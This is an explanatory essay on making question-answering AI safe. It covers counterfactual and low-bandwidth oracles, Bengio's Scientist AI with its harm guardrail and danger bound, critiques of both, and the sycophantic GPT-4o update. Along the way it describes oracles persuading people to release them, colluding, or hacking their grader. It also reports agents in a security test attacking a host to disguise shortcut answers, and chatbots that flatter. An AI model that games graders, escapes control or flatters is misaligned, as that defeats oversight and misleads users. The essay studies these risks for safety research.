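
−(o − m)² − v

where m is the average of F when nobody reads the answer, and v is its variance, a measure of how unpredictable it is. The answer can't change m or v, because nobody has read it. The newspaper's oracle could improve its score by making runs more predictable, but here the oracle can only reduce the first term. The best answer is therefore o = m, the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

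At the first bank, publishing a forecast of p makes the chance of a run 0.1 + 0.8p, and forecasts of 0% and 100% tie for the best expected score. Suppose the chance of a run is 20% in months when the newspaper prints nothing. An erased forecast then has an expected squared error of (p − 0.2)² + 0.16, which is lowest when p is 20%. Erased forecasts of 0% and 100% have expected errors of 0.20 and 0.80.

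When people read the answer, the oracle's reward is zero however good the answer is. The oracle has a reason to answer well only because it must commit to an answer before it can tell whether that answer will be erased, so it must not be able to predict erasures. Erasures must also be unrelated to what it is forecasting. If the newspaper's forecasts go unpublished only when a strike stops the presses, the oracle will describe months with a strike.

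### A forecast for a world without forecasts

When the newspaper prints the 20% forecast, some savers withdraw their money, and the chance of a run rises to 26%. The forecast is then wrong for the people reading it, and the oracle has no incentive to correct it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this kind of error in a small experiment. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When an erasure hid the forecast, a company made its base profit, which was between 0 and 25. When investors and customers saw the forecast, the company made 0.7 times its base profit plus 0.6 times the forecast. The network learned only from the hidden forecasts.

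For a company with a base profit of 6, a fully trained network forecasts 6. If people see that forecast, the actual profit is 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. In the experiment, the error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. The formula implies that even a perfect network would underestimate the profit by 30% of the base value whenever its forecast was published.

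The experiment shows the design's drawbacks better than its benefit. Profits had no random element, and each company had exactly one forecast that would come true. An oracle scored on its published forecasts would therefore have scored highest by giving that forecast, and ordinary retraining would also have settled on it. The counterfactual design is useful where a false forecast can get a better score, as at the bank, but the experiment included no such case.

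Learning only from erasures can also be slow. Armstrong and O'Rourke's chart marks progress every 500 erasures. A newspaper that erased one forecast in a hundred would have to make 50,000 forecasts to get 500 erasures.

The error can help or harm readers. Printing 20% leads to a 26% chance of a run, compared with 50% if the newspaper prints the honest forecast of 50%. But if the chance without a forecast were 80%, the newspaper would print 80% and the chance would be 74%, which is worse than with the honest forecast. The counterfactual oracle doesn't aim for either result.

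Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that an answer that assumes nobody will read it "describes the wrong world" for anyone who does. People consult an oracle so that it will influence what they do. Heitzig would therefore allow the influence but stop the oracle from choosing among forecasts that would each come true.

Heitzig's oracle reports a range, which it calculates by a fixed rule. One end is the chance of a run when nobody publishes anything, and the other is the forecast that repeated retraining would reach from there. At the bank, these are 20% and 50%, so the oracle reports "20% to 50%". Heitzig proves that the true chance will fall within a range like this, even if readers narrow it before they act. The proof assumes that higher forecasts never make a run less likely, and that the reaction to a range always falls within the reactions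 that the individual numbers in it would cause.

This removes the oracle's choice, but savers may not find "20% to 50%" very helpful. Somebody also has to choose the rule. In one of Heitzig's examples, forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% for a startup's success would each come true if published. The basic rule leaves out the two optimistic forecasts, because it starts with no published forecast and people's reactions from there lead down to 10%. A version that includes all three forecasts gives a range of 10% to 90%. The oracle also has to predict how people would react to ranges that nobody has published, and Heitzig leaves open how it could learn this.

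### Questions that a counterfactual oracle can answer

The automatic system has to be able to score an answer that nobody has read. This is easy for a share price, because the price is published anyway. But a clinic that asks whether a treatment will work gets a useful answer only if it tries the treatment after an erasure. The clinic therefore has to commit in advance to trying treatments that nobody has recommended, and some treatments may be too dangerous for that.

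The oracle can answer many questions at once, with a single erasure hiding all the answers and the reward being the sum of their scores. Armstrong and O'Rourke also show how to ask for the most likely outcome and its probability, which requires a carefully chosen scoring rule. Suppose three outcomes have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. Under ordinary squared error, the oracle would do best to name the 20% outcome, because its expected error is 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the 50% outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead use rules whose expected value rises with the probability of the named outcome. One such rule gives the three outcomes expected scores of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the oracle names the most likely one.

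After an erasure, the newspaper might ask a second oracle to fill the empty space. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this, because the first oracle may predict that the newspaper will do so. If the second oracle would print 20%, the chance of a run in months when the first oracle's forecast is erased is 26%, so the first oracle announces 26%. A long enough chain of backup oracles would bring the first oracle's forecast close to 50%, the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was supposed to avoid.

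Rival newspapers could cause the same problem unintentionally. A commenter on Dai (2019), *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that several groups might each build a counterfactual oracle without coordinating their erasures. When one newspaper hides its forecast, savers can still read the other newspapers' forecasts, so each oracle learns from outcomes that the other oracles have influenced.

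### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that its designers know or strongly suspect to be safe, such as the names of companies on a stock exchange. In the strictest version, it can only reply "yes" or "no". An answer that would persuade people to let the oracle out is not on the list, so the oracle can't give it.

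The reward can depend on what happens after people read and act on the answer. For example, an oracle asked to pick the best of five stocks might earn 1 if its choice finishes first, 0.5 if third and 0 if last. But the oracle must earn its whole reward for one question before anyone asks the next. If later results also counted, it could give a series of individually harmless answers that together formed a dangerous message.

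A short list makes elaborate persuasion difficult, but even a one-word answer can be a self-fulfilling prediction that harms the people who read it. Suppose the newspaper asks whether there will be a run on the bank, and savers react to "yes" and "no" as they would to forecasts of 100% and 0%. The two answers earn the same expected reward, as those forecasts do, although "yes" makes a run nine times as likely as "no".

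Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose outcomes don't depend on the answer, or questions that are "top answer preserving". In the second kind, the answer that would be best if the oracle stayed silent is still the best when it speaks. Suppose stock C would gain 10% and stock D 6% if the oracle stayed silent, and naming a stock adds 2 points to its gain. If the oracle names D, D gains 8%, which is still less than C. But if D would have gained 9% with the oracle silent, naming it raises its gain to 11%, which is more than C. The oracle's answer then decides which stock gains more, and it can earn full marks by naming either one.

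This design can also handle questions with no obvious right answer. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions for either kind of oracle, Armstrong suggests asking which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The funders support the oracle's choice and a random one. After a year, they reward the oracle if they think its choice did better. A counterfactual oracle could give similar advice if the funders agreed to support two random projects after each erasure, but with a million candidates, they would almost never test the project it had named.

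If the permitted answers are too short, designers could split a longer answer between two oracles, but the combined answer may be dangerous even if each half is safe. Suppose any five-bit message is safe, but the question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. Each oracle could supply half of the answer from a list of 32 safe messages, but the list doesn't show which pairs are safe. If nobody can check either half until both have arrived, both oracles could gain by producing a message that gets them released. Armstrong and O'Rourke would have people check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before asking the second. This works only for questions that divide into parts people can check separately.

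*Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* goes further, arguing that oracles could cooperate without communicating. If each expects similar oracles to reason as it does, many low-bandwidth oracles could contribute small pieces towards building a hostile AI that later rewards them all. This seems much less likely than two oracles jointly answering one question, because each oracle would have to care about a distant reward and correctly predict how the others will reason. But it suggests that keeping oracles apart may not be enough if they are as intelligent as Armstrong and O'Rourke assume.

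### Incentive without ability

Causal diagrams make the safety claim for the counterfactual oracle easier to check. Everitt and colleagues describe a version in which a biased coin flip determines whether people read the answer or a machine scores it.

Whichever way the coin lands, the oracle can't increase its reward by using its answer to change the world. If people read the answer, the oracle can influence the world but gains nothing by doing so. A more predictable world could help it when the machine scores the answer, but then it has no way to bring one about.

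*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the design as two copies of the world with the same background conditions. People read the answer in one copy, but the reward depends on the other, so the answer has no path to the reward through its readers. The paper's diagram of ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns to match answers that someone has already collected, also lacks this path during training. After training, the system continues to answer as if its answers had no effect on the outcome, even if they now do.

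A diagram like this is useful only if it includes every route by which an answer can affect the world. Everitt and colleagues mention that players of a Super Mario game found sequences of moves that made the game run arbitrary code. If the game's designers had drawn such a diagram, they would not have included an arrow from the controller to the program itself. An oracle that found a similar flaw in the machine that grades it could influence its reward without anyone reading its answer.

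*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) removes the need to actually erase answers, so users always see them. The system learns from the real world but plans with a second model in which people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that would best predict events in that imaginary world, then displays it in the real one.

The drawback is that the system has to predict how people behave after seeing a blank screen, without having observed them do so. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, real erasures supply these observations. Holtman suggests that answers to unrelated questions could also help. If the newspaper printed only a rain forecast last month, savers learned nothing from it about their bank, so their behaviour shows roughly what they do without a bank forecast. But the prediction is still hard to interpret if people in the imaginary world respond to a blank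 screen by asking another oracle.

### Does training produce an oracle with these incentives?

Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that their designs are "both safe and useful". Dai disagrees, although he sees an advantage in the first design. He describes it as supervised learning that continues on randomly chosen cases while people use the system. Because the system can't tell which answers will be used for training, it has no way to behave well in training and differently in use. It can also keep learning as the world changes, but it might perform badly or even dangerously while it catches up.

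His main objections concern what the training produces. A system might learn to pursue something other than a good score on the current question. It might also predict that a hostile government or AI will take control of its scores, and give answers that suit that government or AI.

In the discussion of Dai's post, Alex Turner, who helped devise the penalty for changing what an AI can achieve, objects that the grading system is a physical machine, so it could be hacked. Making it very hard to hack brings back the problem of keeping an AI in a box. Dai replies that the risk seems much smaller if the machine only stores the answer and measures how far that answer is from an outcome the oracle has not influenced. Paul Christiano adds that gradient descent, the usual way of training by small adjustments, would not favour hacking the grader. He thinks the danger is in what the trained system ends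 up pursuing.

Dai then compares two systems that training might produce. One tries to minimise the real difference between its answer and the outcome, while the other tries to minimise the error that the grading machine displays. As long as nobody tampers with the machine, both give the same answers and get the same scores, so the designers can't tell from the scores which system they have. Even the first might try to change the outcome to match its answer. Dai concludes that designers need a system that acts as if it can't influence the outcome even when it can, and he calls this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

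Scoring one question at a time may not prevent long-term planning either. Another commenter imagines a training method that keeps a system unchanged after a success and scrambles it after a failure. A system that arranges for future successes will stay unchanged for longer, so the method selects for it, even though each score covers only one question. The commenter later accepted that this argument doesn't apply to gradient descent, but still thought it might apply to methods that imitate evolution.

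Training on old data also doesn't determine whether the oracle will predict what happens without a forecast or what happens after its own forecast is published. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains that several ways of answering can fit the same historical records equally well and differ only on new questions. If nobody published forecasts when the records were made, both kinds of prediction fit them equally well. The designers might believe their oracle makes the first kind and not discover their mistake until the newspaper prints its answers.

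### An accurate answer from a dangerous source

The contest for good questions produced some ingenious uses for a counterfactual oracle. One entrant suggested asking it to predict the most popular research posts on the Alignment Forum in some future period if nobody saw its answer. Readers would get the ideas early, and the posts would resemble what people would have written anyway. Another proposed that the oracle's owners promise to write a useful message to their past selves a week after every erasure. The oracle would predict the message, which might contain scientific papers or warnings of disasters.

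The second entrant also warned that a hostile AI that appears during the week after an erasure could write the message. An accurate oracle would then deliver it to people in the world where they read the answer. The hostile AI would have to care about gaining control in a world other than its own, but the oracle would need no bad intentions. If one message could include another from further in the future, the hostile AI could appear much later. One suggested precaution is to stop using oracles for a week after a one-week oracle has an erasure. This breaks the chain of messages but doesn't help if the hostile AI appears within that week.

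An accurate answer can lead to harm when someone acts on it, even if the AI isn't hostile. Suppose Wentworth's inventor asks a counterfactual oracle to predict the garage reactor that a team of engineers would design over the next year if nobody saw its answer. The oracle gets a perfect score for predicting what they would draw, and nothing in the answer is there to manipulate him. But the reactor works, and someone can turn it into a bomb. A low-bandwidth oracle asked to choose from a list of designs might reply only "number 17", but even that answer is dangerous if design 17 makes a good bomb.

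## Can an AI be trained to predict without acquiring aims of its own?

Designers choose what training rewards, but they don't write the program that results. Training adjusts a neural network until its answers score well, and many different networks could produce the same answers. One network might only calculate what is likely, while another might pursue an aim of its own and answer well because good answers serve that aim for now. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019, and Dai's main objections to the counterfactual oracle are based on it.

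An aim like this could influence a network's forecasts even if the reward were faultless. If training happened to produce a network that favoured bank runs, it could try to cause one whenever people read its forecast, even if doing so brought it no reward.

Human text is another possible source of aims. Language models begin by learning to predict what people write, and people write to persuade, bargain and protect themselves. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model trained this way may learn to imitate the drives behind the text, including self-preservation.

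Recent findings give this some support. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes an experiment in which language models trained on the narrow task of writing insecure code went on to behave badly in many unrelated areas. Other researchers linked this behavior to internal representations of "evil" personas that the models had learned from their original training text. Nobody had put these personas there on purpose, though it took unusual training to bring them out.

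Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, discuss a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack during a security test. They had already found a shortcut to the correct answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could make those answers look legitimate. The grader never checked how the agents got their answers. Because these agents had tools and a task to complete, the case is weaker evidence about a system that only makes predictions.

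Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, thinks developers could avoid such problems by training a Scientist AI, a kind of system he and his colleagues introduced in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its central component is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no preference about what its predictions cause. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarises the change as replacing "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

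*The Scientist AI*, from LawZero, where Bengio works on the proposal, compares the predictor to the laws of physics. Gravity pulls an apple to the ground in the same way no matter who is asleep under the tree. The designers want a predictor like this, but they have to find it by training a neural network. The 2026 paper argues that training would probably find a safe one.

### Separating claims from facts

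Bengio and colleagues start by changing the training data. An ordinary language model trains on sentences as people wrote them, so it learns to reproduce claims such as "this remedy is safe." A Scientist AI's data instead records that a particular company said on a particular date that its remedy was safe. That record is true even if the remedy is poisonous.

Bengio and colleagues call this kind of record a communication act. Only direct measurements, the results of running programs, and proven statements enter the data as plain facts. Text that makes no claim is also recorded as a communication act. "Hello!" becomes a record that somebody said "Hello!", and "ignore previous instructions" a record that somebody wrote those words. The predictor can then learn why people say such things without learning to say or obey them.

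A predictor that had information only about who had claimed what would be little use to a patient. So for each claim in the data, the system has to include the claim's truth among the possible explanations for why somebody made it. A component called the Explainer proposes explanations, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. If doctors in several countries and a group of patients all report liver damage, "the remedy damages the liver" explains every report at once. A separate reason for each report would make the overall explanation much longer, and the method favours short explanations.

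This works only if facts about the world usually explain what people say better than other explanations do. Bengio and colleagues treat that as an assumption to test. It seems reasonable for statements about liver damage but less so for a rumour about a bank, since most people who repeat the rumour know nothing else about the bank. "People are copying each other" would explain their statements about as well as "the bank is in trouble", so a good predictor would have to give both explanations substantial probability.

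The method for converting raw text into such records is also unfinished. The 2026 paper lists what the conversion must achieve but doesn't supply a program to do it. Since the predictor may train only on converted data, writing that program is a large part of the remaining work.

### A fixed target for the predictor

Once the data are ready, the predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability a statement should have given a prior (a starting estimate) and all the evidence. To calculate it, you multiply each possibility's prior probability by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

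Suppose the prior chance that the cheap remedy is safe for the liver is 70%. Its maker would certainly announce that a safe remedy was safe, but would also say so about an unsafe one 80% of the time. After the announcement, the chance that it is safe is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.74

The announcement barely changes the chance that the remedy is safe, because the company would probably have made it either way. Then a trial that tests directly for liver damage finds it. This result would occur 5% of the time if the remedy were safe and 90% of the time if it were unsafe, so the chance that it is safe falls to about 14%. A model that imitated the company's text would still produce the claim that the remedy is safe.

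In the full proposal, the prior P₀ covers possible causal models of the world, and gives shorter ones more weight. The dataset Dₙ contains n records, and designers fix it before training starts. For a question y in context x, the target is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

The training objective measures how far the predictor's answers are from Pₙ, and is zero only when they match on every question. It doesn't depend on what people do after they read an answer, so the predictor can't improve its score by making bank runs more predictable, as the newspaper's oracle could.

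No computer could calculate this posterior exactly for the whole world. More computing power should bring the predictor closer to it, which is why *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* claims that a Scientist AI becomes safer as it becomes more powerful. But more computing power doesn't add evidence, so if nobody has recorded what the remedy does after ten years, even a perfect calculation may underestimate the danger. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor "honest", meaning that its answers, though they can be wrong, should follow from its prior and its data and should not depend on what effects they will have.

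### Training that ignores consequences

A harmless target isn't enough if designers reward the predictor for its effects in some other way. The proposal therefore requires consequence-invariant training, which never favours a predictor because of what its answers would cause once released. This applies to the objective, each update to the network, and the choice of which version to keep.

The last part of the rule is easy to break by accident. The newspaper that kept whichever oracle had the best record would have broken it, because savers had already read the forecasts it was comparing. To obey the rule, the newspaper would have to compare the oracles on records collected before any of them was used. It could include later events in the data for a future predictor, but not use them to choose the present one.

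The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues want it to treat the release of an answer as an intervention, an outside change to the world that provides no new evidence about the past. At the first bank, it should be able to predict how the chance of a run depends on the forecast the newspaper prints. It could learn this partly from records of other forecasts and partly from small artificial cases that the designers add to the data.

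In the 2026 version, ordinary program code around the predictor, called the scaffold, searches for a forecast that will still be right after people have read it. This improves on the counterfactual oracle and on the 2025 paper's similar suggestion of asking about an imaginary world that the AI doesn't affect.

Sometimes there are several honest forecasts, as in the bank example, which has three. The scaffold must then apply an explicit rule for choosing between them, such as picking the forecast with the lowest chance of harm, which in that example is the 10% forecast. Somebody still has to decide that fewer bank runs are better, but that decision is now written in code that other people can read and dispute.

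### Steering a random walk

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. Their definition uses swaps of possible futures that leave the past and the prior unchanged. A consequence-invariant training process must treat a predictor and its swapped version alike. If training favored a predictor because it led to one of two equally likely futures, swapping those futures would reverse the preference, so the process would not be consequence-invariant.

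Their main example is a counter that starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. Before each move, the predictor announces the chance of a step to the right, and any figure it announces between 25% and 75% becomes the true chance. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one to another.

A predictor could use this freedom to steer events. Suppose it forecasts 75% whenever the counter is below 3 and 25% whenever the counter is above 3. The counter will tend to stay near 3, even though every forecast is correct. Checking the predictor's accuracy would never reveal that it was controlling the counter.

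The definition rules this predictor out because left and right are mirror images. If a consequence-invariant predictor gives a 75% chance of a step to the right at −2, it must give a 75% chance of a step to the left at 2, and so a 25% chance of a step to the right. The steering predictor gives a 75% chance of a step to the right at both positions. At 0, the midpoint, the invariant predictor must give 50%.

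Bengio and colleagues point out two limits of the example. First, a predictor can still steer the counter towards 0. If it announces 75% everywhere to the left of 0 and 25% everywhere to the right, it obeys the rule because it treats the two sides alike, but it still keeps the counter near 0. Second, the amount of protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has and whether the predictor's language can express them. They call this a "critical caveat" but don't analyse it.

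A counter that moves around a circle from a random starting point has more symmetry than one on a number line. Every position is like every other, so an invariant predictor can't steer towards any of them. Banks are much less symmetrical. A run and a quiet month have different causes and effects, and it is hard to see how to swap them while keeping the rest of the world intact, so it is unclear how much the definition would restrict the bank's forecaster. The simpler ban on rewarding consequences would still apply, but it governs how designers train the predictor and can't guarantee how the trained predictor behaves.

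### The guardrail

Before the scaffold releases an answer, a guardrail checks it against a harm H that the designers have described in ordinary language, such as "there is a run on the bank this month". The predictor estimates the chance of H if people see the answer and the chance of H if the system withholds it.

The guardrail compares these chances by their log-odds. For a probability p, the log-odds are

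logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the rule is to withhold the answer if

logit(chance of H if released) − logit(chance of H if withheld) ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the designers set. Suppose releasing an answer would raise the chance of H from 0.001 to 0.002. The log-odds go from about −6.91 to −6.21, a rise of 0.69. With α = 0.5, the guardrail withholds the answer.

Using log-odds makes the rule stricter for rare harms than for common ones. The same guardrail would release an answer that raised the probability of H from 50% to 60%, because that is a rise of only about 0.41 in log-odds, even though it adds a hundred times as much probability. This may be sensible if H is a catastrophe that designers expect to be very unlikely, but it would be a strange rule for a clinic where half the patients already suffer the harm.

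The guardrail can prevent harm caused by reading an answer, unlike a human who checks a plan before acting on it. At the first bank, the chance of a run is 20% if the newspaper prints nothing and 50% if it prints the honest forecast. The log-odds of a run rise by about 1.39, so the guardrail withholds the forecast before any saver sees it. The design assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which may not be true if savers expect a forecast every morning and find an empty space. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis.

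The guardrail checks only for harms that H covers. Suppose the clinic defines H as "the patient dies within a year", and the predictor, if queried, would give the cheap remedy an 86% chance of damaging the liver. The guardrail queries it only about deaths within a year, so the recommendation goes through. "The patient suffers a lasting injury" would be a much better H, and the predictor could allow for several readings of the phrase and err on the side of caution. That definition still wouldn't cover damage to the patient's savings or family.

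Bengio and colleagues admit that they haven't solved the problem of choosing H. They write that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem on its own. But they say H doesn't have to be perfect, because only the guardrail uses it and training never pushes the predictor to find gaps in it. This is a good reply for the predictor, but it doesn't protect the patient's liver. The reply also stops applying if the scaffold searches for the best plan that will pass the guardrail, since a plan can do well by causing harms that H leaves out.

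Small risks can also add up. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of H by 0.4 would all pass with α = 0.5. If their effects accumulate, they raise the chance of H from 0.1% to about 5%. Designers would need a limit for the whole series of answers as well as for each one. The 2026 paper leaves its details to future work.

### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that consistently underestimated the probability of H would approve its own harmful answers. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit compared with releasing nothing. They measure this rise using the exact posterior Pₙ rather than the predictor's own estimates.

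Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces such a predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Before training, a network's settings are random. Nearly all such networks predict badly, but in principle a few would do well by luck. These networks can be sorted into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band.

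C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band. If training were no more likely to produce the dangerous predictors in a band than the harmless ones, C_bad would be 1. In an invented example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1 and would give the designers no information.

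The proof is short. Every trained predictor falls into some band, the chance of danger in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell, and so the average over all bands can't be higher. Almost everything therefore depends on whether the two factors are small, and the larger safety argument needs four things to be true:

- Dangerous predictors are very rare in every band before training.
- Training doesn't concentrate on them, even by accident.
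- Nobody has chosen the prior or the data in order to steer what the predictor does.
- The exact posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail, over the whole series of answers.

The first two conditions matter because real training stops while the predictor still makes mistakes. With unlimited computing power, the predictor would match the posterior, and those conditions would no longer matter.

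The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm needs many mistakes that fit together. In one example, the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to many users who were healthy at the start. The chatbot could cause such harm only gradually. Suppose the guardrail would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users, and only 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given one of those mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

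An appendix gives a similar argument from geometry. If a predictor's errors on a million questions form a vector with a fixed length and a random direction, and 10,000 of those questions matter to H, then on average 1% of the squared error falls on those 10,000. By the paper's formula, the chance that at least 10% falls on them is below one in 10³¹⁰⁰⁰.

Both calculations assume that errors are independent, though Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem itself doesn't. The same network makes all 10,000 judgements about the chatbot, so if it hasn't learned that slow manipulation is harmful, that one gap could cause every mistake. The share of dangerous predictors might then be closer to one in a hundred than to one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

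Their partial answer is that training must include plenty of questions about safety, so a general blindness to manipulation should increase the loss, and further training should reduce that blindness. But a predictor can have a low total loss if manipulation is a small part of its training data. The appendix acknowledges that the supposed rarity could disappear if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

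The argument that C_bad is small relies on consequence-invariant training. Since training has no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, it could favour them only if danger happened to correlate with something it does reward, such as accuracy or consistency. This rules out the most obvious way for training to produce a harmful predictor, but it doesn't show how strong those accidental correlations are.

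Nobody has measured either factor, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice. As a test, they suggest training many predictors, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it, because the search might have missed some. The 2026 paper reports no experiments, but it suggests that evidence could come from training an existing language model further with the new objective and checking whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

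A commenter on the 2025 proposal imagined choosing a network's settings at random until one choice had a low loss, and didn't think people would consider this safer than ordinary training. The comment was about how much computing the method would need, and it came before the theorem. But R_shell is a limit on the chance that almost exactly this method produces a dangerous predictor, so anyone who shares the commenter's intuition has a reason to want measurements before assuming R_shell is tiny.

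### What the bound leaves out

The theorem covers only dangers that come from the predictor itself going wrong. It excludes misuse, such as someone asking an honest predictor how to build a weapon and following the instructions. Karnofsky treated the owner as the main danger of a tool AI, and the proof gives no protection against that danger.

The theorem's definition of danger also excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Suppose the records contain no sign that the cheap remedy harms the liver, so the remedy is safe according to the posterior. A predictor that matches the posterior will recommend the remedy. Even if patients fall ill, the predictor isn't dangerous under this definition, which depends on what the evidence supports and not on what happens.

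Third, the theorem doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the predictor. Lu and Bengio describe a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch and uses the predictor to check whether the patch might interrupt an essential service. The scaffold has a goal and can act, so the whole system is an agent even if the predictor isn't. The predictor may make such an agent safer, but the theorem doesn't show that the agent is safe.

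The guarantee covers one predictor, not several that affect one another, and it doesn't cover questions that attackers design to fool the system. Bengio and colleagues also say they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer has to state its reasons in words, and the training objective penalises reasons that don't support the prediction, but the network might still contain information that never appears in those reasons.

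### Is a predictor really so different from an agent?

In the discussion under *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter liked the direction but thought the paper drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. A network trained to rate chess moves by quality can be called a classifier, but the same network becomes a chess player if you play the move it rates highest.

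A reply argued that how people train a system matters more than what they call its output. At one extreme, a system might take many actions every second for years and be rewarded according to a company's share price. Training would then select for the ability to push the world in a certain direction. At the other extreme, the reward depends only on the output itself, not on its effects. An agent could still emerge by accident, but this seems much less likely. The critic agreed that there was a spectrum and that the proposal moved in the right direction, but expected most of its protections to fail against a system far more capable than people.

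Another suggestion was that a predictor might become an agent once people act on its answers. The best reply was that an agent must adjust its output to what people will do with it, because it is trying to reach a particular outcome. A truthful oracle gives the same answer whatever they plan to do. The route adviser that falsely reported a closed road fails this test, because it chose what to say based on how drivers would react. The reply excluded self-fulfilling predictions, where the true answer does depend on how people respond to it. It also doesn't settle what happens if people ask an oracle to write a robot's control program and then run it without reading it.

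The first critic also raised the familiar problem that several models of the world can fit the same data equally well, so a very intelligent system could choose between them without anyone being able to tell. The 2026 paper's target, a Bayesian posterior, reduces this problem because it averages over all the models, with weights determined by the prior and the data. A predictor that matched the posterior exactly would have no choice to make. Real predictors will only approximate it, so the objection still applies to their errors. The two unmeasured factors concern these errors.

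*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on LessWrong, questions whether a system that never acts can do science. If people who take a remedy recover more often, the remedy may be curing them, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. It often takes an experiment to tell which explanation is right. A commenter replied that a system can learn a lot without experiments by assuming that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The post's author answered that this would produce an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

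The objection is right about causes, but the predictor itself doesn't have to act. A randomised trial is an action, and its results can go into a fixed dataset. Researchers can also ask the predictor which experiment would be most informative, run it themselves and train a new predictor on the results. This would be slower than letting an AI explore freely, and the post's more practical complaint is that Bengio's team will therefore always be behind laboratories that let their systems seek out information.

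The same post warns that training on human data could bring back the malicious characters that the design is meant to avoid. Bengio's answer is to record who said what, and the 2026 paper also says that the predictor shouldn't start from an existing language model. Experiments are needed to find out whether these measures work. The post's other example is harder to prevent by changing the data. If someone asks how to cure cancer, an accurate answer might be to build an AI agent that cures it. The predictor could give this answer without having any aims, and the harm would come from acting on it.

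*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI supervising a more powerful AI can't reliably block every harmful request to it, and that if the Scientist AI were capable enough to do so, people would have little reason to use the untrusted system.

Dung and Mai checked seven methods of making AI safe against seven ways they might fail. In this analysis, which they acknowledged was exploratory, Scientist AI was one of the two methods with the fewest weaknesses. They expected it to avoid deceptive behaviour in training and the kind of broad misbehaviour seen in models trained on insecure code. But they also suggested that agency might emerge almost inevitably in a sufficiently capable system, and that a superintelligent chatbot with no agency at first could still manipulate people into giving it more tools.

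Dung and Mai's clearest objection is that systems trained this way will probably be much less capable than ordinary language models for the foreseeable future, so competing companies would have strong reasons to choose the ordinary ones. They think a publicly funded project might be better able to accept the lower capability, provided it had enough money to build the predictor.

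## What harm have question-answering systems done so far?

Companies have released ordinary language models to hundreds of millions of people without waiting for predictors that have no aims. A chatbot without tools only gives answers, and its objective usually includes whether people like them. Chatbots therefore partly test the claim that a system that only gives answers can still cause harm when its objective leaves something out.

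The test can show whether real developers omit a side effect they care about and whether the omission hurts anyone, but not how a far more capable system would behave. A chatbot may flatter people because training made flattering replies more likely, whereas the oracles that worried Armstrong and Yudkowsky could plan each sentence for its effect on the reader. Even if today's chatbots had done no harm, that would be little evidence that such an oracle is safe.

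### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it published a fuller explanation on 2 May.

That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

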